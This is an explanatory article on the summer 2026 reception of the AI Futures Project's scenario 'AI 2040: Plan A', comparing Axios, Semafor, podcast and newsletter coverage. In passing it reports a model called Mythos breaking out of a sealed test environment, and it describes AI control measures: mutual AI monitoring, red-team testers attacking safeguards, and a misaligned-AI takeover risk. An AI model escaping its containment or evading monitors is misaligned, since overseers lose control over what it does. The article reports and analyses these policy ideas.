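# How AI 2040: Plan A was received in summer 2026

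## What does AI 2040: Plan A propose?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, until 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The authors think AI companies will probably build superintelligence within one to ten years, and that a race to build it first has a high chance of ending in human extinction or a global dictatorship.

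The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, released the scenario on 9 July 2026 (Timewell, *AI 2040 forecast explained*) on a website and as a 90-page PDF. The website also has seventeen supplements, which contain much of the plan's detail, including how inspectors would check data centres, how a secret AI programme might fare, how fast economies would grow, and how humanity might divide up space.

The six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026).

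### From a forecast to a recommendation

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean had previously worked with the blogger Scott Alexander on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario presented as a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation". As Kokotajlo summarised it on a Lawfare podcast, companies automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. The group published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. The year in the title was easy to misread, and in November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

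*AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz writes that one strong criticism of *AI 2027* was that it contained no advice on what to do. Even its happier ending depended on a hard reset at the last moment.

*AI 2040* sets out a course of action called "Plan A". Its authors describe the work as primarily a recommendation. They recommend that governments adopt the plan but do not expect them to, and they predict what would happen if governments did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when it benefits from doing so. Some details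 are neither clearly recommended nor clearly predicted. For instance, the scenario's governments pay Americans a larger share of the wealth from AI than they pay foreigners, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would want the shares to be equal in the long run.

Kokotajlo also ranked the dangers the plan should reduce, with loss of control over AI systems first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. Loss of control is a problem of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend. Kokotajlo thinks people can probably solve alignment with enough time, but that a few months will not be enough.

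### What pushes Washington to act

Little in the scenario's first two years would surprise a reader in 2026. AI systems become more capable and the companies that make them grow richer, but in 2028 the systems still cannot manage programming work without people. AI 2040: Plan A recommends modest steps for this period, such as more disclosure by AI companies, money for inspection technology, and more AI expertise inside government. AI then begins to affect the labour market and becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election.

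Alexander adds a run of "Mythos moments", a reference to the Anthropic model that broke out of a sealed test environment when its makers told it to try. After these shocks, American officials conclude that they have no control over events while the race lasts. Analysts keep warning them that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. So in 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts because it shares some of the worries and is also losing the race. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

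Kokotajlo's own timeline is earlier than the scenario's. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about a year before the scenario's deal takes effect.

### The 2029 deal

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be safe for each to sign even if it expects the other to cheat. Plan A bases the deal on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Chips are easier to track than ideas because only a handful of companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design the advanced ones, and only a few factories make them, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under the deal, these companies sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch the factories.

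Both sides then declare the chips they already own. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and many of the others could be found through sales records. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. Both figures come from the group's own modelling. Untraced chips could supply a covert project, a secret AI programme run on chips hidden from inspectors, but the authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive.

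The declared chips go into licensed data centres that the other country may inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, while Kokotajlo guesses that a crash programme would take six to eighteen months. Because the countries can sign a deal before they are able to check it, the scenario has a first halt, in which AI development stops for roughly six months in 2029. Companies may still run their existing models for customers, because technicians fit the data centres with devices that allow this but block large training runs. Kokotajlo argued that the countries could still begin without those devices, but only by sending people to confirm by touch that the machines were cold and switched off.

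Training resumes under a rule that *AI 2040: Plan A* calls total research transparency. Companies develop new models in special data centres that publish their activity logs online as the work proceeds, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists can see each model's design, training and alignment methods. Data centres that serve customers remain private. Companies also keep their model weights secret. These are the numbers that make up a finished model and let anyone with a copy run it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a forum post, quotes the plan's two main reasons for keeping weights secret. A covert project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove a model's safeguards and ask it for help with biological weapons.

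Another forum post, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), calls this rule the "beating heart" of the plan. That is a fair description because the deal creates no world regulator. Each government licenses and restrains its own companies. When one country sees something alarming in another's logs, it complains, bargains and threatens until the two reach a settlement. Over a year or two, other countries with large AI programmes or a place in the chip supply chain join, and the group takes the name "the Consortium".

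The rule also means America gives up its lead in algorithms, though the deal locks in its lead in compute. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the rule was probably the least likely of the plan's main elements to happen, and that some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

### The 2030s: a rising ceiling, then a halt

In AI 2040: Plan A, AI advances under a ceiling on capability from the early 2030s. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models beneath it, and people all over the world can use those models. The plan aims to spread AI into everyday use across the economy and to help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders so that none holds a monopoly. The economy grows so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling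 a year.

The ceiling limits what AI systems can do but does not stop countries from building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten thousandfold by 2040. The result is a compute overhang, a stock of chips built up while software is held back, which would allow a sudden jump in AI ability if the limit ended.

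AI 2040: Plan A proposes to safeguard the deal through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each major power can destroy the others' new AI data centres if the deal breaks down. China builds its new centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. The chips may also carry off-switches that the rival controls. Losing the new centres would return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

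Under Plan A, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising in the mid-2030s, once AI has reached the level the authors call "top-expert-dominating". At this level, AI is as good as a top human expert in practically every profession, but cheaper and faster. (At another point in the interview, Kokotajlo placed the halt in the late 2030s.) On the authors' default trajectory, AI would pass this level in 2030 and reach superintelligence two months later, an interval that Plan A extends to years.

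They chose this level because they think people could still control such systems without fully trusting them. The AIs work inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do and teams of testers try to defeat the safeguards. Alexander says explicitly that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Under these safeguards, a huge workforce of expert-level AIs does alignment research. The halt has no fixed end and can continue indefinitely if the research fails.

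In the scenario, the research succeeds, and around 2040 governments hand over part of their power. Alexander explains that elected or party leaders keep control of ordinary policy, while aligned AIs take charge of what he calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a launch for no reason, the AIs would refuse. Soon after the handover, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion. Alexander writes that this timing serves the story, and that if the AIs judged in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure of their methods, people should give them that time.

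### The other lettered plans

The scenario's president chooses among five courses, and the authors wrote a short scenario for each of the four they reject.

- **Plan D** ("default" or "do nothing"): companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and the government puts AI in charge of more and more military work to stay ahead of China.
- **Plan C** ("burn the lead"): America spends its head start on safety. Its regulations can cost no more than a few months, since any longer delay would let China win.
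- **Plan B**: America does the same, and gains time by hindering China's AI programme, perhaps through sabotage.
- **Plan S** ("shut it all down"): governments forbid the creation of new AI systems. In the version the authors describe, existing systems keep running and companies may build more data centres to serve them.

Plans B, C and D could each begin with talks. In the authors' versions, the talks fail because the US government will not let China verify US compliance with the deal.

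AI 2040: Plan A treats Plan S, a shutdown, as the most serious alternative. Its main argument against Plan S is that treaties do not last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for about thirty years and then lapsed. If a shutdown ended the same way, the race would begin again, possibly in worse conditions, with little gained in the meantime. According to the paper, even a well-run Plan S might collapse within a decade or so.

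AI 2040: Plan A argues that the possibility of covert projects strengthens the case for its approach over a shutdown. Under Plan A, open projects keep advancing and can stay ahead of a covert one, whereas under a shutdown the covert project would eventually overtake everyone. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that AI at the level of human experts could transform the economy while still being weak enough to control.

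The point about treaties also counts against Plan A, which needs its own deal to last from 2029 to 2040. Kokotajlo answers that such a deal gets stronger over time, because every year the two economies depend more on the data centres they would lose by ending it. He called ten years a round number, not far from the best length in the group's modelling, and said governments should lengthen or shorten the delay as they learn more.

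Plan A and Plan S differ less than their names suggest. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as writing that the best versions of Plan S would stop AI progress first and resume it after several years of thought. The choice between the plans then depends on how long a deal between the two countries would last, and on whether more capable AI early in the deal would help with safety or add to the danger. Kokotajlo said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A.

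### Commentators with a hand in the plan

Two of the people who later explained or criticised Plan A in public had helped to make it. One of them, Alexander, wrote some of the text, though less than he had written for *AI 2027*. The group did not list him as an author, partly for that reason and partly so that he could discuss the plan freely with less embarrassment to them. He discloses this in his introduction, where he also says that he had recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* refers readers who want a fuller account to that introduction.

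The other is the researcher Richard Ngo, who, according to Mowshowitz, helped critique and improve the plan while it was being developed. Ngo then published *Selective Optimism*, a critique of the plan's framing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with part of the critique and now wished the scenario had shown America regulating its own AI companies before approaching China.

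## How did Axios and Semafor summarise it, and is it a pause?

The AI Futures Project showed its essay to Axios before releasing it. Ashley Gold's article, Axios' *First look* (2026), came out on the same day as the essay, 9 July. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti wrote about the plan in a Semafor column the next day. Both had talked to Kokotajlo, and both had to fit a 90-page scenario into a few hundred words. Gold described a slowdown, while Albergotti described a pause. The scenario contains both, and readers soon argued about which word fitted it.

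### Axios: "slow everything down"

Gold opened by summarising the group's advice as "slow everything down", then reported more precisely that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power over more companies and countries. The group hopes the delay will reduce dangers including loss of control over AI, concentrated power, mass unemployment, and governments having no time to make policy. Larsen told Axios that under the plan AI would develop over "maybe a decade or so", rather than the single year he thinks the same development would otherwise take.

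The article's account of research transparency is short and correct. Kokotajlo said companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could "check the AI company's homework". This is a way to hold companies to account, but the AI Futures Project also means it as a way for governments to police each other. Gold left out that second use, along with the inspection of chips and data centres, so the article quotes the phrase "verified slowdown" without explaining how anyone would verify it.

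The article gets two details slightly wrong. Gold wrote that the researchers think people cannot stave off superintelligence, but their view is weaker, since they treat a shutdown as a serious option. Gold also quoted the essay as recommending a deal "between all major world powers". The website's introduction says only "an international deal", and in the scenario the United States and China sign first. Gold had seen the essay before its release, which may explain the different wording.

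The article ends with the political obstacles: a gridlocked Congress, a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tension with China. Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". His remark fits the low odds that AI 2040: Plan A gives its own plan.

### Semafor: a pause and a fairy tale

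Albergotti wrote that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on "a temporary pause of frontier AI research" while the industry builds safeguards. Later in the column, he wrote that the plan "pauses development for a couple of years".

But he did not present the authors as enemies of AI. He said the plan had "more than enough acceleration of AI" to create unprecedented economic growth, and noted that the authors do not expect economic ruin when AI replaces human labour. Kokotajlo told him "We're not exactly de-growthers", and added that people can only enjoy the growth if they avoid the risks.

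Albergotti was right about the growth. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours. The government pays each person a yearly "citizen's dividend", which supports those without paid work. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

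But the column is misleading about where this growth comes from. Albergotti argued that in the real world, existing AI could still drive years of innovation if frontier development stopped today, given more data centres. In the scenario, the growth comes from far more capable systems that companies train after the deal. AI 2040: Plan A calls for AI to match the best human experts by the mid-2030s, but a reader of the column could easily imagine a world that still relies on the AI of 2029.

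Albergotti also compared the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed for the sake of humanity. The comparison fits the American side of the story, because Plan A assumes from the start that America will choose well, but it does not fit the Chinese side, where self-interest and mutual threats hold the deal together. The diplomacy may still be unrealistic, even though it does not depend on Chinese goodwill.

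Albergotti thought the AI safety movement had so far relied on fear, and asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity would be a better sales pitch. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy many people through "clumsy framing", and hoped that "more savvy people" would use the work to craft a more inspiring plan. The authors had already tried some of what Albergotti suggested. Their website calls Plan A a "positive vision", though just after a warning about extinction.

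### The two summaries beside the scenario

| | Axios | Semafor | The scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrase | "slow everything down" | "a temporary pause of frontier AI research" | "scaling slowly and safely together towards superintelligence" |
| What slows down | AI research and the arrival of superintelligence | Not stated | The rise in AI capability, under a ceiling shared by both countries |
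| What stops | Nothing mentioned | Frontier AI research | New training runs at first; later, any rise in capability above expert level |
| When | Until 2040, with no starting date | No dates | In 2029, and again from the mid-2030s |
| For how long | "maybe a decade or so" | "a couple of years" | About six months, then about five years or as long as alignment research needs |
| What continues | Development by companies in several countries | Economic growth and the use of AI | Use of existing models, data-centre building, economic growth and safety research |
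| Verdict | Accurate but incomplete | Right about growth, incomplete about the slowdown, wrong about the length | |

Gold's "everything" is too broad. The plan limits how capable the best AI systems can become, while the stock of chips keeps growing and AI spreads through the economy. But the word has some basis, since the scenario's governments also cap economic growth. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz judged Gold's sentence "not technically wrong" but open to "an obvious misinterpretation". He did not say what that was, but most likely he meant that readers would imagine a decade of stagnation.

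The most serious omission in Gold's article is the plan's two halts. A reader of the article would expect AI to improve slowly but steadily until 2040. In the scenario, AI stops improving for six months, then improves quickly, then stops again for years.

Albergotti's column has the opposite fault. It reports that development stops, but not that it starts again under a ceiling that both countries raise together. It mentions 2040 only in the plan's title, so a reader could not tell that the plan would delay superintelligence by ten years, to 2040.

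### Does anything in the plan last "a couple of years"?

The scenario has no two-year halt. The halt in 2029 lasts roughly six months, and the one that begins in the mid-2030s continues until about 2040, with no fixed end.

Albergotti did not explain his figure. It could have come from Alexander's estimate that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, since the first halt could last that long if companies had to stop training until the equipment was finished. It could also be the time from the deal in 2029 to the early 2030s, when, in Alexander's account, the two countries "make a push to train more AI, quicker". That interval is about two years, but companies are already training new models again for much of it.

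Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the later halt would come in the late 2030s, which would leave only two or three years before 2040. He said this more than two weeks after Albergotti's column, so it cannot be the source of the column's figure, but it does show how easily someone could get the number wrong.

Writers who knew the plan well also had trouble with its dates. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI would pause in the mid-2030s and that people would spend about the next ten years solving alignment. That would last well past 2040, but he also wrote that superintelligence would arrive in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives no length for the first halt and mentions only "a long period of negotiations" before training resumes.

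Plan A contains two pauses, if a pause means that nobody develops more capable AI. On the scenario's dates, they take up about half of the eleven years between the deal and superintelligence. During the other half, AI advances from roughly the level of 2029 to that of the best human experts, so "slowdown" is a better word for the whole plan.

### Tabarrok and Larsen

The sharpest argument over the word "pause" was on social media, between Larsen and Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology. Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* as the first polite example he had seen of a standard dismissal. The economist Tyler Cowen had reposted Tabarrok's side.

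Tabarrok asked whether the best plan was still "pause and let us figure out what to do", and said events had overtaken any credibility this policy once had. He argued mainly from history, asking what anyone could have worked out about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if companies had paused AI in 2023. He said researchers had made a lot of progress on alignment as AI became more capable, and he expected this to continue by default because customers want aligned, controllable products. He also objected to sacrificing property rights and giving power to new institutions without a very clear picture of the risks and solutions.

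Larsen replied, "That's not the plan we recommend," and asked whether Tabarrok had read the scenario. He said AI 2040: Plan A recommends scaling quickly to AI as capable as top human experts, and only then pausing, while AI is transforming the world. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation was "Buy Time" and its main feature was more time for research that might someday solve the problem.

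Larsen was right about the order of events. Tabarrok's first post describes a plan in which people stop AI development and then think. In Plan A, most of the thinking happens after companies have built expert-level AI, so that those systems can do much of the alignment research. This also weakens Tabarrok's example. Researchers who paused in 2023 would have had only that year's weak models to study and to help them, and Plan A sets a much later stopping point partly to avoid that problem. Tabarrok observes that safety research improves alongside AI, and the case for Plan A over a shutdown rests partly on a similar point. Plan A disagrees with him about whether this will still hold when companies race from expert-level AI to superintelligence.

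But Larsen's reply left out the scenario's 2029 halt, which happens when AI is well below expert level. He wrote that the pause comes "only then", after AI has reached that level. His word "quickly" is also hard to reconcile with the website, which describes companies "scaling slowly and safely together". Plan A reaches expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, which is slow compared with what its authors expect without a deal, by about five years, but very fast to someone who thinks such AI is decades away. Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten, where he tells accelerationists that the slowed-down world he pictures, with a cure for cancer by 2035, would outpace their own idea of a fast one.

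Tabarrok was right that the plan's main purpose is to gain time, and that its authors have not yet found the solution they need the time for. Kokotajlo had described a similar purpose to Axios, saying that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Mowshowitz thought Tabarrok was demanding a complete solution before anyone could act. He added that slowing down was still a credible idea, because real slowdowns had just followed the release of Mythos.

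### The authors' own words after July

The authors soon began to use the word "pace". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean controlling when AI above a chosen level of capability is developed, either in one country or internationally. They described Plan A as an international pacing effort. Their definition covers both slowing progress and stopping it completely, so it avoids the argument between Tabarrok and Larsen.

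By the end of the year the group was openly recommending a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to "buy time" and to show China that America was serious. He said America should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S and, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

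Lifland's version is closer to what Tabarrok attacked in July than to what Larsen defended, because it puts the pause before the negotiations. In the scenario, the two governments agree first and then stop. Tabarrok still misdescribed the scenario, but his description would be a fairer summary of the group's advice in December.

### Which sentences survived?

Mowshowitz expected most people who discussed Plan A not to read it. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he listed five ideas that would survive when people condensed it, starting with the one he thought would get the most attention:

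1. We should slow down AI development.
2. To do so, we should make a deal with China.
3. We should monitor the world's main stocks of compute.
4. We should use mutually assured compute destruction.
5. Events will still move very fast, with superintelligence by 2040 and vast economic growth before it.

Mowshowitz had already read Gold's article when he wrote this, so he was partly describing coverage he had seen. The top of the list matches the coverage well. Gold and Albergotti both reported that the authors want to slow or stop AI development, and both mentioned a deal with China.

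Gold and Albergotti covered the rest of the list less fully. Gold did not mention the monitoring of compute, and Albergotti referred only to some "pretty far-out ways" of stopping countries from cheating. Neither described mutually assured compute destruction, although it is one of the strangest ideas in the scenario. The fast economic growth, last on the list, appears prominently in Albergotti's column but not in Gold's article.

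Writers with more room, or more interest in policy, kept the third idea. The blog analysis *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* reduces the plan to "a compute treaty", and Timewell describes a US-China deal with a verification system that delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Timewell's summary is the most accurate of the short ones because it says how long the delay would be and how it would be achieved.

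Mowshowitz's five-sentence list also omits research transparency, which Gold reported and the authors consider central. *Total research transparency would be nice* is entirely about it, though even that post first introduces Plan A as "an arms control deal". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, singled out transparency and diffusion (the spread of AI into everyday use) as the parts of the plan he loved. He liked that the authors try to make AI safer by sharing research widely, where others would lock it down.

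Ngo advised removing all the dates from AI 2040: Plan A, because he thought people would focus on the year 2040 and overlook the details. Mowshowitz disagreed, and predicted that critics would then complain about the missing dates. Semafor's column gives some support for keeping them, because Albergotti left out the target date and instead gave readers "a couple of years", which is more misleading than 2040.

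The AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post that summaries "don't really do it justice", because the plan's purpose was to work things out in detail. It provided no executive summary, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that this put off some of the people who most needed to read the plan. The project's website does have a one-sentence summary, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and adopts mutually assured compute destruction. That sentence leaves out both halts and, apart from compute destruction, is close to what Gold reported.

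## How widely was it discussed in July and August 2026?

People who already followed AI closely argued about Plan A for weeks. It reached a wider public mainly through interviews with Kokotajlo and through newsletters that summarized it for readers in business or in other countries.

### From launch day to the autumn

Axios and Alexander both wrote about the plan on 9 July, the day it came out. Semafor reported a day later that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were already criticising it. On 13 July, Steven Bartlett's popular podcast The Diary Of A CEO released *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a two-hour interview with Kokotajlo. It probably reached more people than any of the written coverage.

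Coverage of the plan soon appeared in other languages. In the week of 13 July the Czech newsletter *Budoucnost s AI* ("The Future with AI") devoted an issue to the plan. The Czech national news site Novinky.cz also covered it that month in *AI povede k vyhynutí lidstva, varoval odborník* (2026). On 25 July the Japanese firm Timewell, which sells AI training and consulting, published Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a long explainer for executives.

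Aventine, a New York organisation that produces a newsletter and a podcast, sent out *A Plan to Tame AI* (2026) on 30 July. Paul Roetzer, whose company SmarterX studies how businesses use AI, made the plan a main topic of his podcast, and SmarterX summarised the episode in *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Kokotajlo explained the plan on Lawfare's podcast about AI and law, and to 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) posted the 80,000 Hours interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI risk.

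Interest continued after August. Hamamoto notes that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Kokotajlo called for AI companies to be more open and to cut the share of their compute used for AI research from about half to around 10 per cent. Neither step requires a deal with China. On 1 October a Russian-language technology site published Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), whose title means "90 pages against one remark". The remark is an economist's objection that the compute overhang would make a later intelligence explosion much faster.

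### Likes, comments and a comparison with AI 2027

By 11 November, the AI Futures Project's launch post had 200 likes, 53 comments and 41 restacks (shares within the newsletter platform Substack). In a follow-up post the day after the launch, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) listed research that would test the plan and invited people to write rival scenarios. That post had far fewer reactions, with 60 likes, 12 comments and 9 restacks.

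The likes are far fewer than the millions of people who read *AI 2027*, but they don't measure how many people read *Plan A*. They were left on a blog post that linked to the scenario, and most people who read something online never click "like".

The coverage, though a rougher basis for comparison, shows that *AI 2027* was still the better-known work in July 2026. Nearly every outlet introduced Plan A by referring to the earlier scenario. Aventine began "You might remember AI 2027", the Czech newsletter opened in almost the same way, and Hamamoto wrote that people all over the world had read *AI 2027*. Much of the interest in Plan A came from people who wanted to know what the same group would say next.

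Some of the comments show close reading. One reader of the launch post praised the detail but argued that Plan A had overlooked an obvious possibility, that the US government might take over the AI companies. The reader cited the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over private industry, and pointed to Prohibition as proof that American politics is capable of drastic measures. They also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

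The authors had considered this to some extent. Their version of Plan B, as Hamamoto describes it, puts the leading American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into a single project under the president's control. But the comment is a fair challenge to Plan A, in which private companies keep developing AI throughout the 2030s. The comments also include a correction to footnote 99, which gave world output growth as "200x orders of magnitude" when the authors meant 200 times.

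### Danger in the headlines

The outlets with the broadest audiences led with the threat, although the plan was meant to be the group's hopeful work. The Diary Of A CEO put a "70% chance of going horribly wrong" in its episode title. The episode's description gave the figure as a 70 per cent chance of human extinction, which is a narrower claim, since the AI Futures Project also fears a permanent dictatorship. The description also advertised "the one plan he thinks could still save us all", but Kokotajlo is less certain than that and has not ruled out Plan S.

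The Diary Of A CEO interview covered the plan. Its chapter list has sections on the 2028 election, a safe path to faster AI, dividends for everyone, and whether Kokotajlo would shut AI down forever if he could. These sections begin about an hour and a quarter in.

Novinky.cz reported in its headline that an expert had warned AI would lead to the extinction of humanity and that he had a plan to prevent it. The shorter headline that the site set for social media included only the warning.

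### What four explainers told their readers

Aventine, SmarterX, *Budoucnost s AI* and Timewell all wrote for people unlikely to read the 90-page plan, and each gave a different impression of it.

| | Aventine | SmarterX | *Budoucnost s AI* | Hamamoto (Timewell), as revised in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | The course of the plan, and its critics | America in 2027 and 2028 | The two halts and the handover to AI | The five plans and the authors' odds |
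| The 2029 halt | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The mid-2030s halt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking and inspecting chips | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Research transparency | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Payments to citizens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Unrealistic but worth discussing | Probably not viable | Too risky; prefers Plan S | Worth reading, but not as prophecy |

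The Czech newsletter gave the clearest short account of the timing. It described both halts and the controlled rise in capability between them, which neither Axios nor Semafor had explained. Its one error was to say that development restarts a year after the deal, but the first halt lasts about six months.

But the newsletter doesn't explain how anyone could enforce the deal. It says China accepts the deal because it is behind and welcomes a slower race, but it leaves out the inspections, the licensed data centres and the threat to destroy them. Without those, the plan seems to depend on two rivals keeping their word, which is the weakness Plan A works hardest to remove.

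Aventine explained that the deal "is designed not to depend on mutual trust", and mentioned joint control of the chip supply and shared knowledge of where chips are. But it wrongly described the audited data centres as being "in neutral territories". China's new centres go in Canada, an American ally, so the phrase obscures the fact that they serve as hostages.

Aventine also said the first step is to slow AI development as soon as possible, but in the scenario the slowdown starts in 2029, after two years of modest measures. Like the Czech newsletter, Aventine left out research transparency.

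SmarterX reported the transparency rule but focused much more on the first two chapters. It quoted the scenario's description of an American economy with "two workforces", 165 million people and millions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). It also highlighted the scenario's AI Transparency Act, which Congress passes in 2027 to little effect, and the data centres under construction in 2028, which cost twice the US military budget. Roetzer said of the 2027 chapter that "none of this is far-fetched at all", and agreed that AI would dominate the 2028 election.

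Roetzer called everything after 2028 guesswork. That is a reasonable comment on a forecast, but the deal begins in 2029, so it sets aside everything Plan A recommends. The rest is a business forecast for the next two years, and SmarterX used it that way, advising companies to plan for a mix of people and AI agents. SmarterX wrote that Plan A is a recommendation and not a prediction, yet ended its article by telling readers that they need not believe "the 2040 forecast".

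### The Timewell corrections

Hamamoto's explainer, the fullest of the four, covers all five plans and stresses the authors' own probabilities. Lifland estimates that if governments attempted Plan A from early 2029, they would have a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 per cent chance of a great future. For Plan D, the race, his figures are 25 and 10 per cent. Five authors also estimated how likely each plan was to happen. By October they gave Plan A 3 to 15 per cent, and all five thought Plan D the most likely.

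Hamamoto also found only one mention of Japan in the scenario's 90 pages, as one of the middle powers in Plan C that ask for a deal and do not get one.

The version of the article available in July and August was less reliable. On 4 October Hamamoto, who discloses that AI helped to produce the article, published a table of eight corrections to the first version. That version dated the plan to around spring 2026. It gave Lifland's 42 per cent as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, although Lifland was assuming that governments had already adopted the plan. It also called Plan S extreme, although the authors think it might be better than Plan A.

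The most serious error in the first version was the claim that a critic had faulted the scenario for predicting 12 per cent unemployment. The critic had objected to 12 per cent *employment*, which would mean that almost nobody works, whereas 12 per cent unemployment would be a bad recession.

One of the corrections may not have fixed an error. Hamamoto replaced the first version's figures for the citizen's dividend with $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, but the original figures match those Alexander published on launch day. The AI Futures Project was still revising its website in late September, so it had probably changed the numbers after launch.

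Accounts of employment may differ for a similar reason. 80,000 Hours put it at 8 per cent by the mid-2030s, while in October Hamamoto found a figure of 17 per cent for 2038 on the website.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticised the plan in a commentary of 15 July, which Hamamoto summarises. He doubted that any realistic scenario had an economy growing by 50 per cent in one year, as the plan's does in 2032. He thought even 50 per cent over five years, or about 8 per cent a year, would be extraordinary for a country as rich as America. He also questioned whether people would accept so little employment, though he acknowledged that AI 2040: Plan A admits uncertainty about the economics.

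### Prefer a shutdown, or propose something better

*Budoucnost s AI* was the only one of the four to argue for a different plan. It welcomed a hopeful proposal from people with a good record, but thought Plan A deliberately balances on the edge of a cliff. Developers cannot predict how much a training run will improve a model, so a run meant to reach expert level could overshoot it. An AI that people can control in ordinary use might also escape control when connected to different tools.

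The author also worried about values. Great philosophers once defended slavery, and people today are surely wrong about other things, so the author thought it naive to expect anyone to work out what is good within a few years, even with help from clever AI. A superintelligence that faithfully did what people now want could make their moral mistakes permanent. This second worry also applies to Plan S, unless the shutdown lasts long enough for people's moral views to improve.

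Aventine listed objections from Ngo, Davidson, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker and Mowshowitz's collection of reactions. It then complained that the response had mostly ignored "the mere fact of such a document", a plan from respected researchers for living safely with AI, and argued that anyone who dismissed the plan should say what would be better. This is a little unfair to the early readers. The Czech author and the commenter on the launch post both praised the group for writing a detailed plan before they criticised it, and the Czech author also named an alternative.

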